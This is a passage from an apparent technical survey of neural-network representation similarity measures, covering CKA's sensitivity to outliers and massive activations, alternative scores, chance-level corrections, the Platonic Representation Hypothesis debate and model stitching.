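The outlier has to move far for this to happen. In the 100-dimension example, a typical input lies about 14 units from the mean. Moving one of 10,000 inputs by 1,000 units along a small dimension lowers CKA from 1 to about 0.71, and moving it by 3,000 units lowers CKA to about 0.11. Davari and colleagues also needed large distances when they moved a single image's representation in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, but much shorter ones when they moved a whole class. They moved the class in a direction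 that kept the classes separable by the same boundaries. CKA fell almost to 0, although one linear classifier labelled more than 90% of the images correctly both before and after the move.

They also showed that training can push CKA to a chosen value. They took a network with 85.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and trained it further to keep its original outputs while bringing the CKA between its layers close to a target. Accuracy was 85.5% when all the layers were made to look alike under CKA and 85.4% when they were made to look different. In other runs, the map of similarities between layers took the shape of a Christmas tree, a carrot or a sword, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. In the network whose layers were made to look alike, the representations of some images from one class had moved far away from those of all the other images. The training objectives did not specify this shift, but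 it is the kind the theorem describes.

These experiments show what is possible rather than what usually happens. Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit CKA and that some of these changes may be absent in many applications. They advise particular caution when the person comparing models doesn't know or control how they were trained, as with models downloaded from the internet, and auditors will often be in that position.

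### Why language models are a hard case

In language models, ordinary training produces outliers as large as the theorem requires. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a handful of values in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600, while the median size was 0.2. These values appeared in only two of the model's dimensions and on two tokens, the first token of the text and the first full stop or line break. They arose abruptly in the second of 32 layers and stayed nearly constant until the thirtieth.

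The massive activations also hardly depended on the text. Over 100 texts, the largest value averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations with their averages, the model performed as before. When they set them to zero, the model's predictions collapsed, and its average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 69% to 37%. The model needs these values, but only as constants that contain almost no information about the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds that after one particular layer, the first token's vector points in almost the same direction whatever the input.

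A rough calculation shows how much one such value can raise CKA when each row of the matrix is one token. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a single value of 2,600 on the first token adds about 2,600² / 1,000, or 6,760, to the variance of its dimension. If all 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA2-7B had values around 0.5, more than twice the median, their variances would sum to only about 1,000. The leading component would therefore do little except separate the first token from the others. If two models both had such a value on the first token, CKA between them would be at least 0.98, even if their representations had nothing else in common.

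A small difference in where the massive activations occur could have the opposite effect. LLaMA2-13B, the next larger model in the family, has them only on the first token. Suppose one model has a massive activation on the first token, and another has two equal ones in the same direction, on the first token and the first full stop. If these activations account for nearly all the variance, CKA is about 0.5, however similar the models are on the remaining tokens.

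CKA therefore depends heavily on which rows are included. *Unraveling Syntax* pools activations from all token positions, though it uses the outputs of attention and MLP blocks rather than the residual stream. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a comparison of 14 language models, uses only the last token of each input. This normally leaves out the first token, but some models also have massive activations on commas, line breaks and words such as "and" and "of".

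Leaving out particular tokens also doesn't remove outlier features, which are dimensions with fairly large values on many tokens. Sun and colleagues found 10 of them in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none were the dimensions where massive activations occur.

The problem is more serious in some models than in others. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) counted how many principal components were needed to explain a given share of the variance at each layer of 25 language models. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few components explained even 95% of the variance in the middle layers. These layers also had extreme values, up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2, the number of components declined gradually, and the largest values in Llama-3-8B were only about 30 to 40. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) attributes the compression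 in middle layers mainly to massive activations on the token that marks the beginning of a text.

The compressed layers still contained information about grammar and word identity. Halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, a linear probe identified grammatical forms, such as plural or past tense, with 96% accuracy. The figure was 97% in GPT-2 and Pythia. In the same Qwen layer, Li and Subramani could also identify which word a token came from 61% of the time. That task has far too many possible answers for two or three dimensions to handle well. CKA on these layers would mostly measure the few dominant dimensions and hardly register the rest.

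### Removing the largest dimensions

The simplest remedy is to remove the dominant dimensions before computing CKA. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the first principal component from their ResNets, the blocks became much fainter. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) study how typing errors and shuffled words change GPT-2's activations. They first drop the five highest-variance dimensions, citing the results of Davari and colleagues.

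Their procedure is simple because both matrices come from the same model, so dimension 5 is the same in each. Two different models have their own large dimensions, so a researcher has to choose which ones to drop from each model. Dropping single dimensions of the residual stream also means CKA is no longer invariant to rotation, because a rotation can spread one large dimension over many. Dropping principal components instead avoids this problem.

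Either way, the researcher must choose how many to drop, and the result can depend on that choice as much as an SVCCA score depends on its cut-off. In the 100-dimension example, removing the large dimension changes CKA from 0.99 to 0 in one case and from 0.01 to 1 in the other. Large components can also be informative. In Kornblith and colleagues' image classifiers, they contained most of what networks trained from different seeds had in common, apparently including information about the classes. The case for removing them is strongest when, as with massive activations, there is separate evidence that they barely vary with the content of the input. In that case, it may be better to remove the few tokens responsible and keep all the dimensions.

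### Procrustes distance and Bures similarity

Another remedy is a score with a gentler weighting. For two representations of equal width, the squared Procrustes distance is

min over rotations Q of ‖R − R′Q‖² = ‖R‖² + ‖R′‖² − 2‖RᵀR′‖∗,

where ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. CKA, by contrast, uses the sum of their squares. Normalised Bures similarity puts the same quantity on a scale from 0 to 1:

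NBS = ‖RᵀR′‖∗ / (‖R‖ ‖R′‖).

If both representations have length 1, the squared Procrustes distance is simply 2 − 2·NBS.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, calculated how much similarity scores fall when one principal component of a dataset is replaced by random noise of the same variance. If λᵢ is the variance of component i, replacing component k lowers the CKA between the original and altered data by λₖ²/Σλᵢ² and the NBS by λₖ/Σλᵢ, so the loss is quadratic in the component's variance for CKA and linear for NBS. The formulas closely matched the scores they computed on five sets of recordings from monkeys' brains.

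In the 100-dimension example, NBS is about 0.50 whether the networks share the large dimension or the 99 small ones, which matches the fraction of variance they share. If noise replaces one small dimension, CKA is 0.9999 and NBS is 0.995. The angular Procrustes score, 1 − (2/π)·arccos(NBS), drops to 0.94 because it changes fastest near a perfect match.

Cloos and colleagues also started from random numbers and gradually adjusted them to raise their similarity to a brain recording. The artificial data captured the recording's smaller components much earlier when the target was angular Procrustes than when it was CKA. On one dataset, CKA came close to 1 while a decoder was still worse at telling from the artificial data than from the real recording whether the monkey was attending to colour or motion. They then searched for data with chosen combinations of the two scores. On the recording they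 tested, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but a high CKA was compatible with a wide range of angular Procrustes scores.

NBS still weights properties by their variance, though linearly. If a property accounts for 1% of the variance, losing it completely lowers NBS by 0.01. If a massive activation accounts for 99% of the variance in two models and occurs on the same token in both, NBS is at least 0.99 even when everything else is unrelated. Switching to Procrustes therefore doesn't remove the need to deal with outliers in the compressed layers of language models.

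### Other kernels

CKA can also use a different measure of similarity between inputs. The most common alternative to the dot product is the RBF kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls, and researchers usually choose it as a fraction of the median distance between inputs. One might expect this to tame outliers, because an input that is already far away can't become much less similar.

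In an artificial test, Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring 1,000-dimensional cubes, then moved one cube away from the other without changing the positions of the points within either cube. Linear CKA quickly fell below 0.2, and so did RBF CKA with a bandwidth of the median distance or half of it. RBF CKA with a bandwidth of one fifth of the median did not change. But in Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test, RBF CKA with this small bandwidth matched layers correctly only 80.6% of the time, compared with at least 99.1% for larger bandwidths. Davari and colleagues suggest that at this setting the score captures only very local and possibly trivial relationships.

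On their ResNets, Nguyen and colleagues also tried RBF kernels and a cosine kernel, which ignores the length of the activation vectors. These produced weaker blocks than the linear kernel, but all the kernels remained sensitive to the dominant images, and removing those images eliminated the blocks in every case.

Researchers increasingly compute several scores together. *Convergence Without Understanding* adds SVCCA and the overlap between each input's nearest neighbours in the two models. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) studies how instructions placed before a user's question change a model's activations. It supplements CKA with Procrustes analysis and cosine similarity, and also copies activations from one run into another to see whether the output changes. This gives evidence about whether the model uses those activations, which similarity scores do not provide.

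No fixed value counts as a high score, even when several scores are reported. Cloos and colleagues looked for the score at which artificial data held most of the task information in a brain recording. On one recording, that score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. For angular Procrustes alone, it was about 0.5 on one recording and above 0.8 on another.

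## Chance levels and tests of the similarity scores

A similarity score means little unless it is compared with the score for two unrelated representations of the same size. For CKA, this chance level approaches 1 when the networks' widths are much larger than the number of inputs. Correcting for it has changed the evidence on whether AI models become more alike as they improve.

### What unrelated representations score

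Suppose that two activation matrices contain nothing but independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, in N rows and d columns. Linear CKA adds up the products of matching entries in the two similarity matrices, K and K′. Away from the diagonal, the entries are positive or negative at random, so the products roughly cancel. The diagonal entries can't cancel, because each is an input's dot product with itself, which is about d in both networks. The N products on the diagonal therefore add up to about Nd². Comparing K with itself gives the same Nd² from the diagonal plus about N²d from the other entries, since squares don't cancel, and so

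CKA ≈ Nd² / (Nd² + N²d) = d / (N + d).

| Width of both networks | Chance CKA with 1,024 inputs | Chance CKA with 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

For networks of different widths, the chance level is roughly the geometric mean of the chance levels for the two widths. This follows from a formula for the RV coefficient in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024). With 1,024 inputs, a vision model of width 768 would score about 0.46 against an unrelated language model of width 1,024, and about 0.62 against one of width 8,192. Better language models tend to be wider, so their similarity to vision models could appear to increase even if their representations were not becoming more alike.

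Real activations usually have a lower chance level than this, because they vary much more in some directions than in others. The d in the formula then becomes the effective number of dimensions. In the previous section's example with one large dimension and 99 small ones, this number is 3.9, so the chance level with 1,024 inputs is 0.004. Chance levels for real layers fall between these two values, so researchers have to measure the chance level on their own data.

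Murphy and colleagues did this for brain recordings, which typically have few inputs and many measurements. They compared two image classifiers with fMRI and MEG recordings of people looking at the same pictures. They then shuffled the rows of the brain data, so that a classifier's response to one picture was paired with the brain's response to another. For MEG, CKA was the same with shuffled and correctly paired data, and for fMRI it was only slightly higher with the correct pairing. The scores rose from early to late layers of the classifiers with both the correctly paired and the shuffled data.

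### Debiased CKA

Because the chance score comes from the diagonal, the correction starts there. Debiased CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues added in an updated version of their paper, has three steps:

1. Compute K and K′ and set their diagonals to zero.
2. From every other entry, subtract the sum of its row and the sum of its column, each divided by N − 2. Then add the sum of the whole matrix divided by (N − 1)(N − 2).
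3. Take the cosine of the angle between the two resulting matrices, as in ordinary CKA.

The second step replaces ordinary centring, which assumes the diagonal is still there. With this change, the products for two unrelated networks add up to zero on average at any width. The score can now be negative, and for unrelated networks it lies slightly above or below zero. In the experiment with brain recordings, debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data and for MEG, and slightly positive for correctly paired fMRI. The fMRI result was the only sign that the classifiers and the brain shared a response to the pictures themselves.

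This correction works only for CKA. It also doesn't help when a researcher computes many scores and reports the highest, because the highest of many values scattered around zero is usually above zero.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known claim about convergence depends on scores of this kind. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks with different designs, goals and types of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, with images and text as the shadows and the networks supposedly recovering the reality that casts them.

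They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and deep networks prefer simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world made up of discrete events. Some networks learn by telling observations that occur close together from observations drawn at random. If such a network learns perfectly, the dot product of its representations of a and b equals, up to a constant,

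log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If every event has exactly one image and exactly one description, these probabilities are the same for images and for text, so networks trained on either end up with the same similarities. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails when an observation loses information. A caption rarely says everything that a picture shows, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

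To test the hypothesis on real models, they used mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input i, S(i) is the set of the k inputs that the first network places closest to it, and S′(i) is the same for the second network. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

overlap = (1/N) Σᵢ |S(i) ∩ S′(i)| / k.

If the three nearest neighbours of a cat picture are a dog, a wolf and a fox in one network and a dog, a wolf and a lion in the other, the overlap for that picture is 2/3. The order and distances of the neighbours don't matter. For unrelated networks of any width, the expected overlap with k neighbours and N inputs is k/(N − 1), because each of the k neighbours in one network has that chance of being a neighbour in the other. With k = 10 and N = 1,024, this is about 0.01.

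Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. They averaged each language model's activations over the caption's tokens and capped extreme values, because transformer activations contain outliers. They then compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest neighbourhood overlap. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbourhoods resembled those of the vision models.

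The highest score was 0.16, well above chance but far below 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that counts as strong alignment. They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same type. They argue that CKA is too strict, since it may not matter whether two models agree on how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. This argument is reasonable, but they chose a different measure after seeing the CKA results. Using the last token of the caption instead of the average also showed no strong alignment.

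### Searching over layers and shuffling the inputs

Gröger and colleagues point out that reporting the best layer pair favours deep models. A model with 32 layers and one with 24 have 768 layer pairs, and some will score above the average by luck. If the chance scores have mean μ and a spread of about σ, the expected maximum over M pairs of unrelated layers is at most

μ + C σ √(log M),

where C is a constant. In a simulation with layers of random numbers, the best CKA rose steadily as the number of layers in each "model" went from 2 to 128. The effect is weaker in real networks, because neighbouring layers resemble each other and so give fewer independent chances.

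Their correction is a permutation null, the set of scores that remain after shuffling which input goes with which. For a single pair of layers it works like this:

1. Compute the score with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation, compute the score again, and repeat until there are, say, 200 shuffled scores.
3. Sort all 201 scores, including the real one, and take the 191st as the threshold. Unrelated representations exceed it at most 5% of the time.
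4. Report (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or 0 if the score is below the threshold.

Shuffling changes nothing within either representation, so the null reflects the width, variances and number of inputs. Calibration works for any score, and calibrated CKA closely matches debiased CKA. Calibration can also reverse a ranking. For example, a pair of wide networks with a score of 0.65 and a threshold of 0.60 gets a calibrated score of 0.125, while a pair of narrow networks with a score of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.20 gets 0.44.

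When a study reports the highest score among many layer pairs, the null distribution has to be built from highest scores too. Each of 200 shuffles applies the same reordering to all layers of the second model, and the researcher scores every layer pair and keeps the highest score. The threshold is set from the resulting 200 scores. Separate thresholds for each pair are too lenient for testing the best one, because each of 768 unrelated pairs would have up to a 5% chance of passing its own threshold, and about 38 could be expected to pass.

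Passing this test shows only that the two representations are related in some way. In the earlier example, two language models share only a massive activation on the first token of every text, which is enough for a CKA of 0.98 when each row is a token. Shuffling all the rows misaligns the two models' first tokens, so the null scores are low and the calibrated score stays close to 0.98. Shuffling first tokens only among themselves would keep them aligned, and the null scores would be high too. Gröger and colleagues likewise warn that grouped inputs need restricted shuffles that keep the groups intact.

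### What remains after calibration

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the picture-and-caption experiment with 204 pairs of vision and language models. The models' widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times that number. For each score, they calculated how closely it tracked the language models' ability:

| Score | Correlation with ability, raw | Correlation with ability, calibrated |
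|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They conclude that most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry came from the width and depth of the models, while the convergence in neighbourhoods is real. A correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, though, and they describe the result as little evidence for global convergence, not as evidence against it. The distances to nearby inputs did not match across models either. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which depends on those distances, showed no alignment after calibration.

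Gröger and colleagues replace the Platonic hypothesis with the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other. They call this a refinement because networks with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbourhoods, though the reverse isn't true. Video models gave similar results, but neighbourhood overlap rose with the language model's ability only for the larger video encoders.

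### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

An input's nearest neighbours tend to be more similar to it when the set contains more inputs. In a set of 1,024 assorted pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle, and a vision model and a language model can easily agree on it. In a set of millions, the vision model's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models still agree when closer neighbours are available.

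They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries but enlarged the set they drew neighbours from, first to a million pairs and then to 15 million. The overlap between a vision model, DINOv2, and a language model, OpenLLaMA, fell from 0.135 with the original set to 0.008 with 15 million pairs at k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. Two vision models, or two language models, still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets, so the size of the set alone does not explain the drop.

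Even an overlap of 0.008 is far above chance with 15 million candidates. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so an overlap of 1% can't show convergence, however unlikely it is by chance. When they kept k at 1% of the inputs as the set grew, the overlap hardly changed. The original experiment also set k at about 1%, using ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs. Koepke and colleagues therefore think it measured agreement about broad categories, and that the "local" agreement that remained after calibration is the same coarse agreement.

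The trend with ability also depended on the number of neighbours, k. With a million pairs, it vanished at k = 10 and returned when k was 1% of the inputs, or 10,000. The researchers then tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs to see whether newer models followed the line fitted to older ones. When they measured ability by four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than guessing their average for every model. When they used HellaSwag, a test of common sense, or the prediction of ordinary text, the trend partly continued. They kept the vision models fixed, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if vision and language models improved together.

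Short captions could explain the gap between images and text, since they leave out much of a picture. To test this, Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs with the help of another AI model. Agreement rose with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Vision and language models then reached 83% to 92% of the agreement between two vision models by CKA, but only 51% to 58% by representational similarity analysis (RSA), the rank correlation between two networks' lists of pairwise distances. Three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA, so the score again depended on a few dimensions.

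Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share coarse structure but arrange the details differently. Among photographs of the same class, where only details differ, RSA reached 77% to 85% of the agreement between vision models. This is a higher share than for the whole set, which fits their conclusion less well.

### Relations or distances

Another objection to the Aristotelian reading is that it compares scores that differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. Either difference could explain why the trend in neighbour overlap survived calibration and the trend in CKA mostly didn't.

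You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separated the two. For a global score without distances they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. A tree on N inputs has N − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks have in common. They then made versions of both scores that also take distances into account. A link or neighbour pair that both networks share counts in proportion to

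exp(−|log D − log D′| / τ),

where D and D′ are its lengths in the two networks after scaling, and a smaller τ makes the comparison stricter.

After the same calibration as in Gröger and colleagues' study, agreement on the links generally rose with the models' ability, as did agreement on the neighbours. Both trends flattened as the researchers required closer agreement on distances. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart the inputs are.

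The tree is less global than this suggests. It always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and two inputs can share such a link only if each is the other's nearest neighbour, so at least half of the links are nearest-neighbour links. The distance test is also strict. At τ = 0.01, which the paper calls moderate, a 1% difference in length reduces a shared link's weight to 0.37, and a 10% difference reduces it to less than 0.0001. A flat trend therefore rules out convergence on near-identical distances, but the networks could still be converging on roughly similar ones.

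### Replies, and the Umwelt hypothesis

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis "already overwhelming" across types of data and model designs, but adds that alignment must also depend on the data used to measure it. Phillip Isola, the senior author of the original paper, says in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that the matter is far from settled. But he finds cases of convergence more informative than cases without it, because scientists look for what is universal. Alexei Efros, who advised three of the four original authors and co-wrote *Back into Plato's Cave*, objects that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain much the same information by design.

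Isola's argument justifies looking for what models share, but it doesn't help estimate how much they share. That estimate depends on the choice of inputs, even when all the models see the same pictures. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) computed CKA between 64 vision models on 23 sets of images. Two models that were relatively similar on one set were not always relatively similar on another. The ranking of pairs by similarity was more stable among models trained on images without labels than among image classifiers. The models' design and size mattered little. A similarity measured on holiday photographs therefore may not hold for medical scans.

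*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a broader philosophical objection, suggesting that reported alignment may partly reflect the growing number of possible spurious correlations. A permutation test addresses the statistical part of this objection, and neighbour overlap passes it. But the test can't show whether two aligned networks represent the world or only share patterns learned from similar data.

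*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation of the alignment. An animal's Umwelt is the part of the world that it can sense and act on, and that matters to it. Bees, for instance, see ultraviolet but not red. Similarly, an artificial network's design, training data and objective determine which regularities it picks up. On this view, two systems align where these constraints overlap, rather than because all systems converge on a single best representation.

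Bosch and colleagues take the Platonic view to imply that whatever networks don't share is error or noise, which should shrink as the networks improve. Their own Umwelt hypothesis predicts systematic and useful differences. They cite the many image classifiers that rely on texture where people rely on shape, and the finding that better performance doesn't always make a model more similar to the brain. These examples count against a strict form of the Platonic hypothesis, but Huh and colleagues had already exempted systems built for a narrow purpose. For large language models, the two hypotheses often predict the same thing because the models have similar designs and learn from much the same text. Their predictions would differ for a model with an unusual objective or unusual data, where the Umwelt hypothesis gives no reason to expect that knowledge from other models will carry over.

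### Tests with known answers

Chance levels set the bottom of the scale, but to test whether a higher score reflects greater similarity, researchers need networks whose real similarity they know. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) introduced six such tests and applied 24 scores to networks for images, text and graphs. Two of the tests check whether networks with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in their individual outputs. Three use groups of networks trained differently and check whether a score rates networks from the same group as more similar than networks from different groups. The last checks whether layers that are further apart in a network get lower scores.

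In a group test especially relevant to auditing, the researchers added an artificial clue to the training data that matched the correct label always, sometimes or only by chance. Only networks trained with a reliable clue should learn to rely on it, and the test measures whether a score separates these groups. The table gives results for BERT on film reviews and for ResNet18, an image classifier, on photographs. In every column, 1 is a perfect result.

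| Score | BERT: outputs | BERT: clue | BERT: layers | ResNet18: outputs | ResNet18: clue | ResNet18: layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | −0.32 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| SVCCA | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Procrustes | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Linear CKA | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Neighbour overlap (Jaccard version) | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

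No score did well on all the tests. Overall, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The Jaccard version of neighbour overlap, which divides the shared neighbours by all the neighbours in either set, was the best choice for images overall. Preprocessing also mattered, since two versions of the Procrustes distance gave substantially different results even though they differed only in whether they first scaled the representations to the same size.

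Most scores in the table perfectly or almost perfectly separated the ResNet18 networks by how much they relied on the clue, but none did as well for BERT. A high CKA between two language models is therefore weak evidence that they rely on the same properties of the text. However, the test covers only the last hidden layer of classifiers, and Klabunde and colleagues note that they can't fully control what a network learns.

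*Convergence Without Understanding* looked for a similar gap between representation and behaviour in large language models. Its main analysis gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 14 models. CKA was higher on the problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). Pairs of models were also more similar on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on those where they gave the same answer (0.906). In mathematics, however, CKA was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). As an after-the-fact explanation, the paper suggests that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike.

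These CKA values are uncorrected and come from small samples of 201 hard problems and 224 easy ones. For random data of width 2,048, typical of the study's smaller models, chance would give about 0.91 on the hard problems and 0.90 on the easy ones. Real activations have fewer effective dimensions, so their chance level is lower, but it is unknown and may differ between hard and easy problems. The results for single subjects are even less certain, because each subject had only 200 problems. Neighbour overlap gives firmer support. With k = 5, it was 0.645 on hard problems and 0.584 on easy ones, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 expected by chance.

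In the same study, models had a higher average CKA with one another before training, when their weights were random (0.864), than after it (0.612). Neighbour overlap was also higher before training (0.592 against 0.435), and both values were well above the chance level of less than 0.01. Even a random transformer preserves some of the structure of its input, so similar texts tend to stay close together. Shuffling the inputs destroys this similarity, so a permutation null doesn't correct for it. Measuring what training contributes requires a separate comparison with untrained networks.

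The paper concludes that training drives models apart from a shared starting point, and that the remaining similarity comes from their common design and the statistics of language. The overall scores don't establish the source of that similarity, because the same scores could result if the models lost their initial agreement and gained a different kind by learning the same things.

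## Model stitching

Model stitching joins the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another and measures how well the combination performs. Unlike the scores in the previous sections, which only compare activations, stitching runs the later layers on them. The result therefore has a concrete unit, such as percentage points of accuracy, and shows whether one network's later layers can use another's activations.

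### How to stitch two networks

A researcher takes two trained networks, a sender A and a receiver B, and freezes their weights. The stitched network consists of A's layers up to layer i, a small trainable layer s called the stitch, and B's layers after layer j. For an input x, it computes

B_{>j}(s(A_{≤i}(x))).

If the stitched network is about as accurate as the receiver, the sender's activations can replace the receiver's own. The stitching penalty is the stitched network's error minus the receiver's.

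There are two main ways to train the stitch. Task-loss matching trains it on the receiver's task, using the correct labels y:

min over s of E[ ℓ(B_{>j}(s(A_{≤i}(x))), y) ],

where ℓ is the usual classification loss and E is the average over training inputs. Direct matching trains the stitch to reproduce the activations that the receiver would have computed from the same input:

min over s of E‖s(A_{≤i}(x)) − B_{≤j}(x)‖².

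Direct matching needs no labels, and for a linear stitch it is ordinary least squares. The researcher runs the receiver's later layers only after fitting the stitch, to see how well they work with its output. Task-loss matching, by contrast, allows any activations that lead to the right answer, including ones the receiver would never compute itself.

The stitch has to be weak, because a powerful one could learn the task on its own and make any sender look compatible. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) showed that retraining all the receiver's layers, instead of a single stitch, could fail to distinguish a trained sender from an untrained one. Researchers therefore usually choose an affine map, a matrix plus a constant vector, and apply the same map at every position in an image or to every token in a text. Even this is not very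 restrictive, since a matrix between two layers with 512 channels has about 262,000 adjustable numbers.

The result of stitching can depend on its direction. Almudévar and Ortega consider an ideal case in which the stitch can be any function and the receiver's later layers make the best possible use of their input. They prove that stitching A into B then preserves B's performance exactly when A's activations contain all the information about the labels that B's do. A's may contain more, so showing that the two hold the same information requires stitching both ways. Almudévar and Ortega divide the stitched network's accuracy by the receiver's in each direction and report the lower ratio. If both networks are 90% accurate, and stitching gives 88% one way and 60% the other, the score is 60/90, or 0.67.

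### Early results on image classifiers

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced stitching and called the stitched networks "Franken-CNNs". The receiver was AlexNet, which had an error rate of 43% on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Connecting another network's front with no stitch raised the error rate above 99%, as expected if the neurons don't correspond. With a stitch trained on the labels, replacing the first layer did not raise the error rate, even when the front came from a network trained to recognise places. Replacing all five convolutional layers raised it to 50% with a front trained on ImageNet and to 65% with the front trained on places. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers are generic and later ones more specific to the task.

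Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test what they called the Anna Karenina scenario, in which all successful networks are alike inside. For each of several network designs, they trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their seed, then stitched them at many layers. The penalty was at most about 3 percentage points. They also stitched networks trained on unlabelled photographs into one trained with labels, with a penalty of up to 5 points. In a smaller version of this experiment, CKA between the two kinds of network ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points.

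Labels mattered little for the early layers. The first half of a network trained only to tell animals from objects, or trained with half the labels randomised, worked about as well as the first half of a network trained on the correct ten classes. The exception was a network trained entirely on random labels.

Stitching sometimes improved the receiving network. The early layers of a network trained on 25,000 images raised the accuracy of one trained on 10,000, and the early layers of a wide network raised the accuracy of a narrow one, but not the reverse. A symmetric score such as CKA can show that two such networks differ, but not which one improves the other. Bansal and colleagues took the improvement as evidence that more data and greater width produce better versions of the same representation.

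They also argued that stitching rightly ignores useless activity. Adding 1,000 neurons with random outputs to a layer makes it no worse, and a stitch can discard them, but CKA between the old and new versions of the layer falls. For a layer of 512 independent neurons with the same variance as the random ones, it falls from 1 to √(512/1,512), or about 0.58.

This is an advantage when the extra neurons are noise. But task-loss matching ignores any information that isn't needed to predict the labels. If the receiver can classify inputs without a property that an auditor cares about, the sender could lose all information about that property without increasing the task loss. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the task, but reply that networks tend to learn similar representations for many natural tasks.

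### Late layers in place of early ones

Bansal and colleagues had stitched only layers in matching positions. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and stitched each block of every network into each block of every other. They found that a layer from one network could replace almost any layer at an earlier relative depth in another, although they had expected most layers to have one good counterpart. Even the last layers of one network could replace the first layers of another with little loss of accuracy.

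Accuracy was low for nearly all pairs that included an untrained network, so the stitches were not simply too powerful. Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. Late layers may still contain everything the receiver needs, or the stitch may produce unrealistic activations that happen to trigger the right answers, which they called hacking. To test for hacking, they measured how far the stitched activations were from those the receiver normally computes. The distance was usually larger than with a directly matched stitch, but not by enough to settle the question.

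Almudévar and Ortega's theorem makes the result less surprising. A late layer of a good classifier contains nearly all the information about the class, which is all that task-loss matching requires. The layer may have lost the textures and edges that an early layer detects, but the stitched network can classify the input without them. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the two layers do similar things.

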